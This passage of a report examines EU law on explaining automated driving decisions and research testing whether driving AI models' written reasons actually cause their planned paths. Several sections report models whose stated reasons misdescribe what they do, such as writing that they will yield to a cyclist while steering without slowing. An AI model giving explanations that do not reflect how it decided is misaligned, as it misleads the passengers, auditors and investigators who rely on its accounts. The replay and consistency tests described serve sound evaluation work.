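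A pedestrian has a more plausible claim, because the car processes data about her when it predicts where she will walk and decides whether to yield. If it hits her, the effect is certainly significant. But she would have to persuade a court that a driving manoeuvre is a "decision" under Article 22, and a judgment about credit scoring does not settle that. She would also have to show that the data relate to an identifiable person, which is probably true of a clear image of her face but might not be true of a moving shape labelled "pedestrian". Under Article 11, a company that cannot identify someone in its data generally does not have to answer an access request unless that person supplies details that make identification possible, though the time and place of the collision might be enough.

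Both could make a simpler request under Article 15, which also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a computer made a decision about them. A passenger could ask for cabin video and trip records, and a pedestrian for footage in which she is identifiable, although the company may have to obscure other people. These records might show what happened but not why. Companies normally have one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests.

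The video might also no longer exist. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests. A company that deletes its video after a week under a genuine retention policy may therefore have nothing to give a pedestrian who asks a month later.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a more direct right to explanation. If a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role an AI system played in it. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The annex also lists safety components used in managing road traffic, but Article 86 expressly excludes them. The right therefore doesn't appear to cover a pedestrian hit by a self-driving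 car, although that would seem an obvious case for it.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI that is a safety component of a type-approved vehicle from nearly all of the Act's provisions, including the right to an explanation in Article 86, because the EU regulates vehicles separately. A passenger or pedestrian therefore cannot use the Act to ask why a car braked or failed to brake. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules for such components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, which include automatic logging but not the right to an explanation.

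## Driving models that write out their reasons: whether the words match the cause

Some newer driving models write a sentence explaining each plan as they make it. An operator could read that sentence to a passenger, store it for an investigator, or collect thousands for an audit. These explanations would nominally reach level 4 of the IEEE draft, the level for reasons, and would take up almost no storage. But researchers who tested such models in 2025 and 2026 often found only a weak link between the stated reason and the car's planned path.

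### What a single network leaves out of the log

Uber's software in 2018 had separate modules for labelling objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's own path. Engineers had designed the data that passed between these modules, so investigators could read it. The NTSB learned from this data that the system kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg.

An end-to-end model replaces these parts with a single network. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, removing the hand-designed interfaces lets engineers optimise the whole system together and improve it by adding data. Jiang (2025), in *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, names poor interpretability as a weakness of the approach. The network's intermediate steps between the camera image and the path are only large arrays of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning, so an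 operator could log all of them and still be unable to tell which ones represent a pedestrian.

Engineers can also train the network to label objects, so that the log includes labels again. But Uber's system used its labels to plan, whereas an end-to-end model may plan a path without using the labels it produces. A correct box around a pedestrian would show that the network could detect her, but it wouldn't establish whether detecting her affected the planned path.

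### From LINGO-2 to Alpamayo

Written reasons are another attempt to fill this gap. The British developer Wayve built an early example, LINGO-2. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* describes it as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. Such a model takes in images and text and produces both text and driving. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, LINGO-2 converts camera images into units that a language model can process, adds the car's speed and route, and produces a path and a commentary.

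NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write the reason before they plan the path:

1. A language model that accepts images receives recent camera frames, the car's recent motion and any route instructions.
2. It writes a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its cause, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk".
3. A separate network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into acceleration and steering for about the next six seconds.

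*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action expert can draw on everything the language model has stored while processing the images, the car's motion, the instructions and the text. The sentence the model writes can therefore influence the path, but the images and the motion can also influence it directly. Only tests can show how much each of them matters.

#### Where the reasons come from

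Alpamayo learned to give reasons from labelled recordings of other drivers. NVIDIA selected moments about half a second before a driver slowed, swerved or otherwise changed behaviour. Labellers chose a decision from a fixed list and looked for its causes in the preceding two seconds of video, so that they could not cite later events. People labelled roughly a tenth of the 700,000 video segments, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

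This procedure prevents some bad explanations, but the labels are still an onlooker's best guesses, because nobody asked the drivers why they had acted. Alpamayo therefore learned to write explanations that an onlooker would find convincing. NVIDIA compared GPT-5's grading of the labels with human grading and found 92 percent agreement, which shows that GPT-5 and the human graders judge plausibility similarly.

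NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours the ones that score well. One score came from an AI judge that compared the model's reason with the reference label. A second was 1 if the text matched the planned movement and 0 if it did not. A third rewarded safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. The matching score penalises a model that writes "slow down" and accelerates, but not one that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" when it is slowing for a van, because the movement is the same.

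#### The reported results

The paper reports that the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult scenes than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. The simulated tests covered only 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, so a few events could change those percentages a lot. Reinforcement learning improved the match between text and action by 37 percent, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded that match.

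These gains suggest that learning to write reasons can help a model drive, but not that the reasons are true. A model also doesn't need to be large to drive well in simulation. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only model with 68 million parameters (adjustable numbers) beat two 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo models in NVIDIA's own simulator.

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan. But Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* describes the models mainly as teachers, from which developers train smaller models for use in vehicles. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company released the weights of the larger Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* discussed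 models that can work within the limits of a car's own computer. Testing the teacher would not show whether a smaller model's reasons were faithful, because the smaller model might learn to reproduce the teacher's sentences and paths without the connection between them.

### When the text was written

The value of an explanation such as "Slowing for the cyclist" depends on whether it was an input to the plan, a commentary produced alongside the plan, or another model's later interpretation of the log. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

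| Text | Example | For an auditor | For an investigator | For a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written before the plan and fed into it | Alpamayo | Something to test: do plans change when reasons do? | A lead, and a record of one input to the plan | An immediate reason, which may be false |
| Written alongside the plan | LINGO-2's commentary | Evidence of what the model can describe, not of how it decides | A sign of what the network could recognise at the time | Reassurance that the car has noticed the cyclist |
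| Written later by another model | GPT-5's labels for NVIDIA | A quick way to sort thousands of events for human review | A draft reconstruction to check against the log | A clear answer after the ride, limited by what the car recorded |

A driving model's design can prevent its written reasons from affecting its path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) excludes a model called OmniDrive because its path planner does not receive the text of its reasoning, so changing that text could not change the path. An auditor should therefore ask for a diagram of what feeds into the planner before reading the reasons.

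A model that writes its account later has a particular weakness because it usually has information about what happened. Given a recording of a car braking beside a pedestrian, it will tend to cite the pedestrian as the cause. It may well be right, but it is inferring the cause from the same evidence a human investigator would use.

### Testing a stated reason

An investigator can check a written reason with Doshi-Velez and colleagues' replay test, which changes the named cause to see whether the plan changes. In an example with invented figures, a car approaching a crossing at 30 mph slows down and logs "Slow for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk". A van ahead has also just braked. The investigator runs the same model 20 times on the stored images and 20 times on the altered ones, because the plans start from random numbers.

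| What the investigator changes | What the model writes | Average planned speed after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Slow for the pedestrian | 12 mph |
| The sentence, replaced with "Keep speed, the road is clear" | – | 13 mph |
| The images, with the pedestrian removed | Slow for the van | 12 mph |
| The images, with the van removed | Slow for the pedestrian | 28 mph |

Replacing the written explanation hardly changed the plan, so the model was not relying on it. Removing the pedestrian didn't change the plan either. In the final replay, with only the pedestrian ahead, the model still wrote that it was slowing for her but planned to continue at 28 mph, so its explanation was false. A reader of the original log would have concluded that the car brakes for pedestrians, but in this scene it would have driven at her.

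If the speed had stayed at 12 mph in the last replay, the pedestrian and the van might each have been enough to make the car brake. Removing them one at a time would then make both look irrelevant, so the investigator should also remove them together.

Manalu and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Alpamayo-1.5. The model wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane." When the researchers erased the truck from the images and ran the model again, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. The two explanations gave opposite directions, so at least one misdescribed the path. The original reason also failed the test, because the model planned much the same path without the truck.

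However, the researchers kept the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car had already begun to move right because of the truck, the truck could still have affected the second run through that motion. To rule this out, an investigator would have to remove the truck starting at an earlier moment and let the car drive the whole approach again in simulation.

### What the tests found

#### Changing the words

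Manalu and colleagues tested four models by changing their reasons. Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, so they measured how much further the path moved after a real change than after a paraphrase. If *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one, the effect of an edit is

*d*(edited reason) − *d*(paraphrased reason).

They compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked, without editing anything, whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" planned a path that ended on that side. They tested ORION on a different set of scenes from the other three.

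| Model | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision | Shift with cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but deleting the text affected the path more than changing the decision did. The text therefore described where the car would go fairly well, but was a poor explanation of why it went there. An auditor who checked only for contradictions would have rated AutoVLA highly.

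Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a changed decision, though the effect was about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak. That seems a little harsh for this model, because the rewritten decision moved the end of its path about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison.

The model's poor score on direction may partly reflect how direction was measured. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift, after which the car returns to its position, so a car could nudge left as stated and still end up slightly to the right. But the typical endpoints of the "left" and "right" groups were only 1 centimetre apart, and one would expect a larger difference if the model's words predicted its path well.

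Testing a model by editing its written reasons also raises a safety objection. If a tester changes the text to "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text and brake. A model that followed every false sentence would pass the test but be dangerous. Ignoring a false sentence is therefore not a driving fault, but it does mean the sentence can't be used as proof of what caused the car's action. Testers can avoid this problem by removing the pedestrian from the images instead, because the car then has no reason to brake for her.

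#### Driving without reasons, or without sight

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained their own models with and without certain kinds of information. They used about 50,000 samples from recorded drives and scored the models' three-second plans out of 100.

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with written reasons | 92.56 |
| The same, with a contradictory decision inserted into its reasons | 92.39 |
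| Images, motion and route, without written reasons | 92.58 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasons, without motion or route | 54.56 |

The model that received no images scored slightly higher than the one that did. It had learned to continue the car's recent movement, which is usually a good guess for the next three seconds. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the recorded motion given to a model that received images and wrote reasons. The model still wrote correct reasons for, say, a left turn while planning a right turn, and the researchers found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

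This is strong evidence about the models they trained, but if a blind model gets 92.92, the test contains too few moments when the car has to react to something new. Reasons might matter more at those moments, which are also the ones investigators ask about.

#### Adding a hazard

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, painted hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9 percent of cases and chose an appropriate path in 15.4 percent. Its text and path were both appropriate and consistent with each other in only 4.6 percent. In one scene with a painted cyclist, the model wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down.

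The group, which includes an NVIDIA researcher, trained a model with an extra reward for consistency between what it saw, wrote and did. The model succeeded in 7.6 percent of the 66 scenes, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five successes instead of three, too few to show that the method works. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, and an AI judge did the scoring, so the percentages are weak evidence of how these models would respond to a real cyclist.

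The training produced a clearer gain on ordinary recordings from Germany, where 61.4 percent of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 percent for a model trained only to plan accurately. The average error in the planned paths was about 4 percent higher. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, because a model can write a coherent account and still compute its path some other way.

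#### Asking questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether a parked car affected what their own car was doing. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 percent, nearly 34 points below the general-purpose model it was compared with. Some of its errors may be answers in the wrong format, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong.

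Across the thirteen models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the average error in the planned path. That is too few models to establish that the two are unrelated, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The result is still a reason not to accept a driving model's fluent answers as evidence about its driving.

Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that contradicted each other in a single scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found a clear average effect across hundreds of scenes. Both findings can be right if the text affects the path in some scenes and not in others. An investigator would therefore have to test the scene in question rather than rely on a model's average score.

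### What a later replay needs

All of these tests require someone to run the model again. After a crash, that depends on what the operator kept:

- The exact version of the model, with its settings. The name is not enough. Manalu and colleagues tested an Alpamayo-R1 that they describe as having had no reinforcement learning, while NVIDIA's paper reports results for one that had. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 20 GB, so an operator could easily archive every version it puts on the road.
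- The inputs as the model received them, including the order and timing of the camera frames, any resizing, the car's recent motion and the route instructions.
- The random settings, both for choosing words and for the numbers from which the path starts. If these are missing, an investigator can run the model many times and report how often it brakes, but cannot say which of those runs matches what happened.
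- A simulator, if the question is what would have happened after the first few seconds.

Storing the model's inputs may take less space than storing raw sensor data. In an example from NVIDIA, the model reduces each image to 448 by 280 pixels. Four cameras at ten frames a second would then produce about 15 MB of uncompressed data a second, or 450 MB for a 30-second clip, compared with 30 GB for the illustrative raw clip discussed earlier. An investigator could reproduce the model's plan from the small images but could not tell whether the resizing had erased a distant pedestrian, so the operator would still need to keep some of the originals.

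Before changing anything, the investigator should check that the replay produces the plan in the log. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar check by first feeding each model its own unedited reason. If an unchanged replay gives a different plan, the investigator cannot attribute later differences to the edits.

### Why a replay can still mislead

Erasing an object from an image can leave traces of it. Manalu and colleagues threw out scenes with leftover traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights, and chose an editing tool that people had rated 4.61 out of 5 for realism and accuracy. But a network may react to patterns that people don't notice. If it brakes for a smudge where the pedestrian used to be, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the pedestrian had no effect on the original plan. Erasing an irrelevant object of about the same size, such as a bin on the pavement,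 would help show whether the editing itself affects the plan.

Simulators add their own errors. In the one NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1, other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. If the car brakes sooner than it did in reality, a motorcyclist behind it will not brake in response, and the simulator may show a collision that a real rider would have avoided. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the reconstructed images become less reliable there. An investigator may need those cases to find out what would have happened if the car had swerved into another lane.

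Whoever runs the replay also chooses the scenes and edits. Outside researchers could test Alpamayo because NVIDIA published its weights, but a commercial robotaxi operator may refuse to release its model's weights. A regulator with the power to demand a replay could instead specify which object to remove and have the company run the model in front of an inspector.
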